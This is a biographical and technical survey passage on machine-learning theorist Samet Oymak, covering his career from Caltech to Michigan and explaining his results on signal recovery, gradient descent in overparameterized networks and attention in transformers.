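# Samet Oymak: career and research from Caltech to the University of Michigan

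## Education, posts, honours and main collaborators

Samet Oymak is a machine-learning theorist and an associate professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the University of Michigan, where he directs the SOTA Lab (Statistics & Optimization for Trustworthy AI). Machine learning means fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Theorists in the field try to prove when the fitting will work, for example how much data a method needs or which of many possible answers it will reach. These proofs usually hold for simplified models and idealized data, so theorists also run experiments to see whether the behaviour they predict appears in the larger systems people use. In *bio*, his short professional biography, Oymak places his research where machine learning, optimization and statistics meet.

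Much of his work since he became a professor in 2018 concerns gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reduce its error L(θ) on the training examples. Each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. An overparameterized model, which has more parameters than training examples, can usually fit those examples perfectly in many different ways. Some of these fits do badly on new data, so it matters which one gradient descent reaches. Since 2023 his main subject has been the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. Transformers use attention, a step that weighs the tokens of the input (words or pieces of words) by their relevance and combines them.

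### Degrees and posts

Oymak won a silver medal at the 2005 International Mathematical Olympiad in Mexico and entered Bilkent University in Ankara the same year. He coached the Turkish olympiad team while at Bilkent and graduated in 2009 with a BS in electrical engineering. In his CV, Oymak (2025) lists one paper from that period, on resolving collisions between wireless signals. He then went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he ranked first in the electrical engineering qualifying exam in 2010, received an MS in 2011 and did his doctorate under Babak Hassibi.

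Oymak defended his doctoral thesis on 12 June 2014, according to the title page of *Convex Relaxation for Low-Dimensional Representation* (Oymak, 2015), and began a postdoctoral post at Berkeley that September. The degree is dated 2015, and his CV lists him as a doctoral student until June of that year. The thesis is about convex relaxation, which replaces a hard search for a simple solution with a problem that has no misleading local minima and that a computer can solve reliably. The examining committee included Hassibi, Joel Tropp and Maryam Fazel. Tropp later co-authored work with Oymak, and Fazel did so both before and after the defence.

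At Berkeley, Oymak divided his time until June 2015 between the Simons Institute, a centre for the theory of computing, and the AMPLab, a laboratory for large-scale data analysis. His sponsor was Benjamin Recht, who works on optimization and machine learning. Oymak then worked in industry, as a software engineer at Google (June 2015 to January 2017) and on the research staff of the Voleon Group, an investment firm that uses machine learning to trade (January 2017 to February 2018).

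These industry years left a gap in his publication list, with no conference papers in 2016 and one in 2017. Five journal articles from 2017 and 2018 partly fill it, each co-written with Hassibi, Tropp, Recht or Mahdi Soltanolkotabi (discussed below).

Oymak was an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside, from February 2018 to June 2023. The University of Michigan hired him as an assistant professor that August. The regents approved his promotion on 15 May 2025, effective 25 August, according to the university's *Recommendations for Promotions* (2025). Its *Regents approve faculty promotions* adds that he was promoted to associate professor with tenure. In the same month he also became a visiting faculty researcher at Google Research. His old Riverside home page also mentions an adjunct professorship there, which his CV omits.

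Oymak (2026) still gave his position as associate professor at Michigan in *Reasoning with Language Models*, a seminar at Middle East Technical University in Ankara on 7 May 2026. The biography printed with the talk omits his Google appointment, so it does not show how long that visit lasted.

### Honours

Oymak's first research prize was the Charles Wilts Prize, which Caltech gave him in June 2015 for the year's best doctoral thesis in electrical engineering.

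Oymak received his largest award in 2021, while at Riverside. It was a CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports faculty early in their careers. He lists it at $559,000 for 2021 to 2026, out of funding shares that total $3.15 million. The project is called "Foundations of Resource Efficient Machine Learning". UC Riverside's *Samet Oymak receives NSF CAREER Award on resource efficient machine learning* (2021) explains that current methods often need good data, expensive hardware or a lot of computing power, which fields such as healthcare and mobile computing lack. Oymak planned to design models under explicit limits on these resources, so that machine learning could run with fewer human-made labels and on more kinds of hardware. The test application was hydrology, with efficient models for predicting and managing water supplies, and the teaching plan included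 live broadcasts of his lectures.

The NSF abstract gives more detail on the theory. On the statistical side, the project aimed to find the trade-offs between the amount of data, the quality of its labels and the accuracy of the resulting model, and to use them to design better loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces). On the computational side, it covered model compression, which shrinks a trained model with little loss of accuracy, and algorithms that choose the model's architecture, compression scheme and loss function together. His 2021 papers fit this outline closely. One analyses the pruning of neural networks, another gives guarantees for automated architecture search, and two more design loss functions for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. The grant therefore paid for work that was already under way when it began, as is fairly common with such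 awards.

Three companies have given him faculty research awards, and here the subjects change with the date:

| Award | Year | Project | Amount to Oymak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research Scholar | 2022 | Training suited to data that differ from user to user or source to source | $60,000 |
| Adobe Data Science Research | 2023 | Cheaper use of language models, with Jiasi Chen | $25,000 |
| Amazon Research Award | 2024 | Architectures for language models beyond the transformer | $250,000 |

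The Adobe project concerned cascades, which try a cheap language model first and call a more expensive one only when the query seems to need it. A paper on cascades under a fixed budget, with Chen as a co-author, followed at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Michigan's department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science gave Oymak its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2025, the year he received tenure.

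### Teaching and service

At Riverside, Oymak taught probability and stochastic processes from 2018 and a seminar on deep learning in 2020. From 2021 he also taught an introduction to deep learning and a course on optimization for machine learning. At Michigan he created "Foundations of Large Language Models", first offered in winter 2024 and again that autumn and in autumn 2025. Oymak gives its enrolment as more than 100, which is large for a new advanced course. He also teaches the department's general machine learning course.

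By August 2025 three students had completed doctorates with him: Yahya Sattar in 2023, Mingchen Li in 2024 and Xiangyu Chang in 2025. Sattar went to Cornell as a postdoctoral researcher, Li went to Meta as a research scientist, and Chang was due to join Huawei. According to his lab's home page, *Statistics & Optimization for Trustworthy AI*, Yingcong Li has since received a doctorate and Xuechen Zhang has defended a thesis on efficient reasoning in language models.

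Most machine learning research appears at a few large annual conferences, and Oymak helps run several of them. Reviewers score the submissions, area chairs turn the scores into recommendations, and senior area chairs supervise the area chairs. He was an area chair for NeurIPS in 2023, when the organizers named him a notable area chair, and for ICLR in 2024. He was a senior area chair for NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and the lab's page lists him in that role for both NeurIPS and ICML in 2026. He is also an associate editor of *Transactions on Signal Processing*, a journal in the field of his doctorate.

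### Co-authors

Oymak's most important collaborators on the theory in the next sections are Babak Hassibi, Christos Thrampoulidis and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi. Hassibi, a professor of electrical engineering at Caltech, was Oymak's doctoral adviser, and the two began publishing together in 2011. Thrampoulidis, another of Hassibi's doctoral students, has since taught at the University of British Columbia. His first paper with Oymak, from 2013, analyses the error of the LASSO, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero entries. Soltanolkotabi has taught at the University of Southern California. His first article with Oymak, from October 2017, is about estimating parameters from nonlinear observations.

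The counts in the table below come from the publication list in Oymak's CV and cover conference papers and journal articles from 2011 to August 2025. They exclude workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and one book chapter. They follow the CV's entries, two of which repeat papers listed elsewhere.

| Co-author | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
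| Hassibi | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Thrampoulidis | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Soltanolkotabi | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| All entries by Oymak | 26 | 7 | 40 | 32 | 105 |

Hassibi co-authored all but one of the 26 entries up to 2015. The exception is a paper on clustering large graphs, written at Berkeley with Recht and others. Hassibi and Oymak's co-authorship ended with two papers in 2017, during Oymak's industry years and before he had his own laboratory. After returning to university research, Oymak published three conference papers alone in 2018 and 2019, all on learning with neural networks or similar nonlinear models.

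Oymak and Soltanolkotabi collaborated most from 2019 to 2021, and most of their seven papers from those years are about how gradient descent behaves on overparameterized models. Oymak worked with Thrampoulidis in two separate periods. Their four papers up to 2017 are about signal recovery, and Hassibi co-wrote all of them. The two resumed their collaboration in 2020 on different subjects. Their later work includes the pruning and imbalanced-data papers that match the CAREER project, and a 2022 paper on training across many devices that ICML chose for an oral presentation, as it did for about 2% of papers.

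Oymak, Soltanolkotabi and Thrampoulidis have written only two papers together. The first, at NeurIPS in 2020, analyses classification into more than two categories when the data have very many dimensions. The second, at ICML in 2023, extends their collaboration from older problems to transformers. It studies the role of attention in prompt-tuning, which adapts a trained model by learning a short addition to its input while most or all of its parameters stay fixed.

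Oymak's other frequent co-authors include Maryam Fazel, who has written with him since 2011. Necmiye Ozay, a professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and of Robotics at Michigan according to her *(not too) Brief Bio*, has written with him on control and dynamical systems since 2019. Ankit Singh Rawat has been a co-author since 2023, most recently on an ICLR 2026 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Oymak, Samet*. Oymak's former student Yingcong Li wrote twelve conference papers with him between 2021 and 2025.

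Li is an author of 11 of the 32 entries since 2023, while only three include Soltanolkotabi or Thrampoulidis, so the work on transformers comes much more from Oymak's own students than from his earlier collaborators. The count understates Thrampoulidis's role because the table omits "Transformers as Support Vector Machines", a 2023 preprint he co-wrote. Oymak gave at least five invited talks under that title in 2023.

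## Theorems on signal recovery and neural network training

### Recovering a signal from few measurements

In his thesis, Oymak studied how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. The signal is a vector x of n unknown numbers, and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. The m measurements are y = Ax + z, where the matrix A holds the weights and z is noise. When m is smaller than n, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements, even without noise, so recovery is possible only if the signal has structure. The signal may be sparse, meaning that few of its entries are nonzero, as many medical images are after a suitable transform. It may also be a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. A table of film ratings is approximately low-rank if a few tastes explain most people's ratings.

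Searching directly for the sparsest vector that fits the measurements is impractical, because if 10 of a signal's 1,000 entries are nonzero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of positions for them. Convex relaxation instead looks for the fitting vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For matrices, the corresponding penalty is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. Maryam Fazel had introduced the nuclear norm as a convex substitute for rank, and it appeared again years later in Oymak's theory of attention.

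Any other signal that fits the noiseless measurements has the form x + w, where w is nonzero and Aw = 0. The relaxation therefore recovers x exactly when adding any such w increases the penalty. The directions in which the penalty does not increase form a cone, and the signal's effective dimension δ measures the cone's width. (Formally, δ is the average squared distance from a random Gaussian vector to the cone spanned by the penalty's subgradients, or slopes, at x.) If A is random, the cone almost always contains no such w when the number of measurements m is above δ, and almost always contains one when m is below δ. Recovery therefore changes sharply from failure to success as m passes δ, which is called a phase transition.

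For a signal with k nonzero entries, δ is at most about 2k(ln(n/k) + 1), or 112 in the example with 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000. David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out the threshold for sparse signals, and Oymak and Hassibi did so for low-rank matrices. They found that about 6rd measurements are enough for a d × d matrix of rank r. For 40 × 40 matrices, which have 1,600 entries, Oymak, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2013), in *The Squared-Error of Generalized LASSO*, estimated δ directly:

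| Rank r | Free parameters, r(2d − r) | Effective dimension δ | Simple bound, 6rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 179 | 240 |
| 3 | 231 | 450 | 720 |
| 5 | 375 | 663 | 1,200 |

So the relaxation needs roughly twice as many measurements as the matrix has free parameters, a low price for a method that runs quickly.

These thresholds are for one given matrix and measurements with Gaussian weights. The thesis's bound for recovering every matrix of rank r with the same set of measurements is about 16rd measurements. Simulations usually show the same threshold for other kinds of random weights, but proofs lagged behind. For weights of +1 and −1, Oymak gave a short argument that about 7δ measurements are enough.

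### The LASSO error formula

With noise, exact recovery is impossible and the question becomes how large the error is. The generalized LASSO balances the fit to the measurements against a convex penalty f. In its constrained form it picks the vector that fits y best among those whose penalty is no larger than the true signal's. Oymak and colleagues proved that, when the noise is low, its squared error is about

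σ² · δ / (m − δ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each measurement. Ordinary least squares, which uses no structure, has the almost identical formula σ² · n / (m − n − 1). Knowing the structure thus amounts to replacing the number of entries n by the effective dimension δ.

If δ = 200, the squared error with 250 measurements is 200/50 = 4 times σ². It falls to σ² with 400 measurements and to σ²/3 with 800. The error grows without limit as the number of measurements approaches the phase transition, and is 20σ² with 210 measurements.

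The proof rests on Gordon's lemma, an inequality about Gaussian random processes. It relates the LASSO, which contains an m × n random matrix, to a simpler problem that contains only two random vectors. In the simpler problem the only unknown left is the length α of the error, and for large m it comes down to minimizing

√m · √(α² + σ²) − √δ · α.

The first term shows how much a larger error raises the objective, and the second shows how much the estimate lowers it by fitting some of the noise in directions that the penalty allows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula, α² = σ²δ/(m − δ). It is harder to show that the real LASSO has the same error as the simpler problem. The proof applies the lemma to the LASSO, then to its dual, and a third time to show that any estimate with a different error would give a clearly higher objective value. Mihailo Stojnic had developed the approach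 for sparse signals, and Oymak and colleagues extended it to any convex penalty.

The theorem requires independent Gaussian measurements and noise, a large m, and a fixed ratio δ/m below 1. The formula is sharp only below some unspecified noise level. At higher noise it is still an upper bound, so the error relative to σ² is largest when the noise is small. When m is below δ, the error can exceed any multiple of σ².

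The constrained form is awkward in practice because the user has to know the true signal's penalty in advance. The usual alternative adds λf(x) to the misfit and leaves the user to choose λ. Oymak and colleagues proved a similar formula for one such version and showed that the best λ gives essentially the same error as the constrained form. For the most common version, which squares the misfit, they had only a conjecture backed by simulations. *Asymptotically Exact Error Analysis for the Generalized ℓ₂²-LASSO* (2015) later proved the conjecture in the limit of low noise.

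### Matrices with two structures

Some signals have two structures at once, such as sparsity and low rank. In X-ray crystallography, detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. A standard method replaces the unknown vector x with the matrix xxᵀ, because the measurements are linear in that matrix. The matrix has rank 1, and it is sparse if x is sparse. It seems natural to expect that penalizing both the ℓ1 norm and the nuclear norm would require fewer measurements than penalizing either alone.

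Oymak, Jalali and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneously Structured Models with Application to Sparse and Low-rank Matrices*, proved that recovering a sparse, low-rank matrix by combining the ℓ1 and nuclear norms can require as many measurements, up to a constant factor, as using the better norm alone. A d × d matrix of rank r whose nonzero entries all lie in a k × k block can be described by on the order of rk numbers. Recovering it takes on the order of k² measurements with the ℓ1 norm alone and rd with the nuclear norm alone. When the nonzero entries and the singular values are well spread, any combination of the two norms needs at least on the order of the smaller of k² and rd. This holds for every convex function that increases with the two norms, however they are weighted. A nonconvex method that directly penalizes the rank and the numbers of nonzero rows and columns would need only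 about rk measurements, up to a logarithmic factor, but it has no efficient algorithm in general and so serves only as a benchmark.

Suppose r = 1, k = 100 and d = 1,000. Ignoring constants, the combined penalties need about 1,000 measurements to recover a matrix with about 200 free parameters. If d doubles, the number of measurements needed also doubles, although the number of parameters stays the same. The theorem describes this growth but gives only a weak estimate for any one problem, because its general lower bound for Gaussian measurements includes a factor of 1/100. It does establish that a method needing only about as many measurements as there are parameters would require a new relaxation, built for both structures together.

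### Where gradient descent ends

In signal recovery, the penalty determines which of the many solutions that fit the data the method returns. Neural network training often has no such penalty, so the solution depends on gradient descent and its starting point. Oymak studied this dependence in his first work at Riverside with Mahdi Soltanolkotabi.

Suppose a linear model has two parameters and fits the data perfectly whenever θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) goes straight to (1, 1), although (2, 0) and (5, −3) fit equally well. From (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). In each case it reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

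Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved a looser version for nonlinear models. Their main tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. They assume its singular values stay between two positive numbers, a and b, in a ball around the starting point, and that the Jacobian changes little within that ball. Each step of gradient descent then removes at least a fixed fraction of the training error, so the error converges to zero at a geometric rate. With small enough steps, both the final distance from the starting point and the length of the path are at most b/a times the distance from the starting point to the closest perfect fit.

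If b/a is 3, for instance, gradient descent may end up three times as far away as necessary. The theorem doesn't constrain the direction, so the endpoint may not be near the closest fit. It is also harder to apply with more training examples, because they widen the gap between a and b and enlarge the ball in which the assumptions must hold.

In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) showed how large a network with one hidden layer must be for the assumptions to hold. The network has d inputs and h hidden units. It starts from random weights, and only the hd weights leading into the hidden layer are trained. For smooth activation functions and typical data, gradient descent fits any n labels once hd exceeds a constant times n². Earlier results required the number of hidden units itself to grow as a power of n. The bound for random inputs is worse with the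 far more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and requires hd on the order of n⁴/d².

With 10,000 examples, 1,000 inputs and every constant set to 1, the theorems require 100 million weights, or 100,000 hidden units, in the smooth case and 10 million hidden units in the ReLU case. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, having more weights than examples by a constant factor seemed to be enough, which here would mean a few dozen hidden units. They hoped to close this remaining gap between the theorems and the experiments.

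### Wrong labels and rare classes

A network that can fit any labels can also fit wrong ones, so zero training error does not show that it has learned anything useful. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak studied when gradient descent fits the correct labels before the wrong ones.

Their model has K tight clusters of inputs. All points in a cluster share one true label, but some fraction of the labels in each cluster is wrong. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1. If the fraction of wrong labels is at most one eighth of the smallest gap between two classes, a network trained with early stopping predicts the true label of every training point, including the mislabelled ones. Training takes at most on the order of K steps when the clusters are well separated. The number of hidden units needed depends on the clusters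 and not on the number of examples.

Gradient descent fits the correct labels first because of the Jacobian's singular values. Near the starting point, each step multiplies the error along a singular direction by about 1 − ηs², where s is the singular value and η the step size. Correct labels are the same within a cluster, so they line up with the few large singular values, while wrong labels differ from those of their neighbours and line up with the small ones. For example, if ηs² is 0.5 for the correct part and 0.0005 for the wrong part, ten steps remove 99.9% of the first error but only 0.5% of the second. A companion theorem shows that the weights must move far to fit a wrong label next to a correct one, at least on the order of the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the points.

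Li and colleagues replaced a share of the 50,000 training labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones and trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on new digits. With early stopping, its predictions on the training images matched the true labels almost 100% of the time, even with half the labels corrupted. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the losses on clean and corrupted examples were nearly separate at 30% corruption and began to overlap at 50%.

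The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem. The theorem allows at most 25% wrong labels with two classes, and under 3% with ten evenly spaced classes. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires very tight clusters. But its explanation fits the deeper network trained on CIFAR-10. For 10,000 photographs of airplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values were more than a tenth as large as the biggest.

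Fitting every example also causes trouble when some classes are rare. The traditional remedy is to give rare examples more weight in the loss, but once a model can fit every example, long training tends to produce the same classifier whatever the weights. Ganesh Kini, Orestis Paraskevas, Oymak and Thrampoulidis showed this in a simplified setting in 2021. Their alternative loss multiplies and shifts the model's scores by amounts that depend on the class. The multiplication leaves rare classes a wider margin for error at the end of training, and the shift helps early on. AutoBalance, also from 2021 and by Oymak, Thrampoulidis and others, chooses these adjustments automatically by checking the results on held-out data.

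### The lazy-training objection

Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach made the main objection to this kind of proof in "On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming", first posted in 2018. If the parameters barely move, the network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point. Its hidden units keep roughly the random features they began with, and training only changes how the network combines them. Chizat and colleagues showed that scaling up the output can make almost any model "lazy". In their experiments, image-recognition networks became less accurate when made to train this way, so they doubted that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

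The objection applies to the theorems on network size. In the example with 100 million weights, the weights start at a total length of about 10,000 and move about 100, or 1%, if the constants are again 1. The assumptions that imply this short distance also keep the features almost fixed. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi saw the short distance as an advantage, since it might explain why large models do not overfit.

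The best answer to this objection in their own work is a measurement by Li and colleagues. They found that the Jacobian's singular values had a similar distribution before and after training on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some of the structure the theory relies on persists in a realistic network. This answers the objection only partly, because the singular values can stay the same while the corresponding singular vectors, and so the features, change completely.

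Later work has largely closed the gap in network size. In 2020 Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong showed that a two-layer network in the lazy regime can fit arbitrary labels once its weights sufficiently outnumber the examples, rather than the square of the number of examples. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) weakened the conditions for gradient descent itself to converge and allowed both layers to train.

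The more important advance has been to prove that networks learn features. Soltanolkotabi contributed to this in a 2022 paper with Alex Damian and Jason Lee on learning polynomials of degree p in d inputs that depend on only r hidden directions. Lazy training needs on the order of dᵖ examples to learn them, while gradient descent that moves the first layer substantially finds the relevant directions and needs only about d²r + drᵖ. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is about 22,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. Greg Yang and Edward Hu had shown in 2021 that even an infinitely wide network can learn features if its weights and step sizes scale correctly with width, and developers have since used their scaling rules to tune large models.

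The Riverside theorems are now mostly of historical interest. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times and never reach zero training error, so the question of which perfect fit gradient descent finds does not arise in the same form. The lazy picture has held up better for fine-tuning, where a trained model adapts to a small set of examples. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning with a suitable prompt often behaves like training a linear approximation of the model.

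## The turn to transformers: theory tested by experiment

The talks Oymak lists for 2022 are about fairness, overparameterized models and learning many tasks at once, while five of his 2023 conference papers are about transformers. The earliest came out in January, when he was still at Riverside, so he changed subjects before he moved to Michigan.

### Attention and in-context learning

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers. To update a token z, attention scores every token x₁, …, x_T of the input against it. The score of x_t is x_tᵀKQᵀz, where the query matrix Q and the key matrix K are learned in training. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A third matrix transforms the tokens, and the output is their weighted average.

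Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores gives 87%, 12% and 2%, so larger query and key matrices concentrate attention on fewer tokens. A full transformer layer runs several attention steps in parallel and feeds the results into a small ordinary network. Large models stack dozens of such layers.

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Given "berry, baya, apple, manzana, banana", a language model can infer that the task is translation into Spanish and continue with "plátano".

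### What a trained prompt can do

*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (Oymak, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) studies prompt-tuning, which trains a few vectors added to the input, in a setting where only some tokens carry a reliable signal. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. A fraction ζ of its tokens equal q + yw, where the vector q marks a token as relevant and w carries the label. In photographs of two species of bird, q would separate bird from background and w would separate the species. The other tokens equal −δ(q + yw), where δ is 0 in half of the inputs and a large number Δ in the other half.

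Plain averaging fails here. If ζ = 0.4 and Δ = 3, the average token is 0.4(q + yw) in half of the inputs and −1.4(q + yw) in the rest. Because the sign flips, a linear rule that classifies one half correctly misclassifies the other. Oymak and colleagues proved that self-attention does no better than guessing, whatever its weights, once Δ exceeds 1/(1 − ζ)², or about 2.8 in this example. But a single trained prompt vector gives perfect accuracy. If it points along q, relevant tokens get positive scores and the others get zero or negative ones. Making the vector longer then moves almost all the weight to the relevant tokens. The softmax is essential, because attention with linear weights gets at most 75% accuracy on a similar distribution.

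The result for self-attention assumes an output layer that treats all positions alike. If the output layer can weight each position differently, self-attention fails only when an adversary chooses where the relevant tokens go.

They also proved that, when the irrelevant tokens are noisy, three well-chosen gradient steps can find the prompt and the classifier. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to d/ζ⁴, so halving ζ, the share of relevant tokens, multiplies it by 16.

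The image experiments had more mixed results. Oymak and colleagues trained a vision transformer on pictures tiled with CIFAR-10 photographs, then adapted it to CIFAR-10 photographs embedded in larger ImageNet scenes. With all 50,000 training examples, ordinary fine-tuning of the model's 5.4 million parameters beat prompt-tuning, which trained at most 460,800. With 500 or 100 examples per class, the best version of prompt-tuning did better, probably because fine-tuning overfits small datasets. The theorem gives a different reason for prompt-tuning's advantage.

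### In-context learning as learning across tasks

Oymak and his student Yingcong Li had been working on multitask learning, in which one model learns many related tasks. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) applied this multitask view to in-context learning. It treated the transformer as a learning algorithm that takes the examples in the prompt as its dataset and produces a prediction rule, so that training the transformer means searching for a good algorithm.

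Suppose training uses T tasks with n examples each, and the model predicts every example from the ones before it. Li and colleagues bounded how much worse the trained model does on fresh data from these tasks than the best model of its type. For a model with p parameters, the bound is roughly

(1 + K log n) · √(p / (nT)).

Apart from the logarithm, quadrupling either the number of tasks or the prompt length halves the bound.

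The dependence on n was the hard part because an early example in a prompt influences all the later predictions, so their errors are not independent. Li and colleagues handled this with a stability condition, which requires that replacing one of m examples in the prompt change the expected loss by at most K/m. The effect of one example on all later losses then adds up to about K log n, instead of growing in proportion to n.

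They proved that transformers with several layers satisfy the condition if the attention weights are small enough, but K grows exponentially with depth. In a 12-layer model with a standard loss, K is at most about 21 if the weight limit in the theorem, Γ, is 0.1. If Γ is 1, the limit on K rises to 1.3 billion, which makes the error bound useless. In their experiments, predictions became more stable as the prompt grew, so the condition seems more realistic than their proof of it.

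For new tasks, the theory's error bound falls only with the number of training tasks, T, because more examples of old tasks do not make up for the difference between old and new ones. In experiments on linear regression with d inputs, the error on new tasks depended on T/d², so doubling d required four times as many tasks. Model size had little effect, even across a 64-fold range of parameter counts. Li and colleagues did not prove this pattern. They pointed out that an ideal method would need only about d tasks, so transformer training may use tasks inefficiently.

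These experiments used a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on random regression problems. With 256 numbers per token, the model had roughly 9 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

### Attention as a support vector machine

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. It finds the shortest vector w for which yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every point xᵢ with label yᵢ. The points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, are then at distance 1/‖w‖ from it. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had shown that gradient descent on the standard logistic loss converges to the same direction as w if the groups are separable, even though the loss has no margin term.

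Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, found a similar result for attention. They extended *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), which had made the connection two months earlier for a simpler model. Their transformer has one attention layer and a fixed linear prediction head v, so only the attention weights train. In each input i, with label Yᵢ, a token's usefulness is Yᵢvᵀx_it. The output is a weighted average of the tokens, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the most useful one. Softmax never quite gives a token a weight of 1, so the matrix W = KQᵀ keeps growing during training and only its direction can settle. The direction comes from the problem

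minimize ‖W‖_F subject to (x_i,best − x_it)ᵀ W zᵢ ≥ 1

for every input i and every token t other than the best one. Here zᵢ is the query token, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The constraints require the best token to beat each of the others by at least 1 in attention score. This is a support vector machine that separates tokens within an input, where the ordinary kind separates whole examples.

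For example, an input might have two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 0), where (1, 0) is the better token and the query is also (1, 0). The only constraint is then that the top left entry of W is at least 1, and the smallest such W has a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this W by 5 gives the better token 99.3% of the weight, and multiplying it by 10 gives it 99.995%.

Now add a second input with tokens (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), of which (0.6, 0.8) is the better, and the query (0, 1). Two matrices are of interest:

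| | W | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Frobenius norm | rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2 |
| Smallest nuclear norm | rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |

Both satisfy the two constraints exactly. Training W directly favours the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm. Real transformers train K and Q separately, which favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the convex substitute for rank from Oymak's early work. If the size of K and Q is measured as half the sum of their squared entries, the smallest pair that produces a singular value s has √s in each factor, for a total of ½(s + s) = s. The smallest total for W is therefore the sum of its singular values, which is its nuclear norm. The Frobenius norm adds up their squares instead, so it does less to push small singular values to zero.

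Tarzanagh and colleagues proved the nuclear norm result for the regularization path, meaning the best weights under a size limit as the limit rises to infinity. They did not prove it for gradient descent on K and Q, though in simulations gradient descent agreed with the regularization path. For gradient descent on W, they proved convergence only under favourable starting conditions, and gradient descent can settle on tokens that are better only than their closest competitors.

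The theory also assumes that each input has one best token and that some W can separate the best tokens from the rest. The second assumption holds for almost all datasets if d is at least the number of inputs and at least one less than the number of tokens per input. In 500 random problems with five inputs of five tokens, gradient descent found the best tokens more often as d grew, and nearly always when d was large. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjectured that this holds under precise geometric conditions.

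A nonlinear head may need a mixture of several tokens. For this case, they proposed that W has a fixed part that sets the proportions of the mixture and a growing part that excludes all other tokens. The formula matched the trained weights with an average correlation above 0.99 in the higher-dimensional tests. However, the problems were tiny, with three inputs of four tokens each and d up to 10, and the researchers left out runs in which it was unclear whether a token had been excluded.

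### Later work and the limits of one layer

Bhavya Vasudeva, Puneesh Deora and Christos Thrampoulidis removed some of these restrictions in 2024. They found conditions on the data under which gradient descent reaches the max-margin direction without a special starting point, and proved how fast it gets there with adaptive step sizes. The same year, Heejune Sheen and colleagues proved the nuclear norm result for training K and Q separately, with infinitely small steps and a suitable starting point. Oymak's group moved from predicting labels to predicting text in "Mechanics of Next-Token Prediction with Self-Attention" (2024), where attention first selects a group of high-priority tokens and then mixes them.

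All three analyses still cover models with only one attention layer, which restricts what the model can do as well as how it trains. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform a simple lookup, in which it finds where the current word last appeared and copies the word that followed it. Language models seem to rely on this operation for some of their in-context learning, so a theory of one layer leaves out part of what most needs explaining.

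The low-rank result is also hard to apply to large models. It guarantees that the rank of W is at most the number of training inputs, which is no restriction when there are billions of them. GPT-3's design already limits the rank of each W to 128, with each token represented by 12,288 numbers. The max-margin direction describes where training goes if it continues forever, but developers stop long before that. The support vector machine is best seen as an exact account of attention's tendency to concentrate on a few tokens, not as a prediction of any deployed model's weights.

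### Training at test time

Test-time training uses labelled examples from the prompt to adjust a model's parameters to a new task before the model answers. In *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025), Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues worked out how much one gradient step of this training helps. The two lead authors are Oymak's students, and Soltanolkotabi is a co-author.

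Their model is a single attention layer without the softmax. It receives n examples of a noiseless linear task with d inputs as context and takes one gradient step on k further labelled examples. If pretraining covered all directions equally, the step lowers the error by about

k/(k + d) · d³/(n + d)³,

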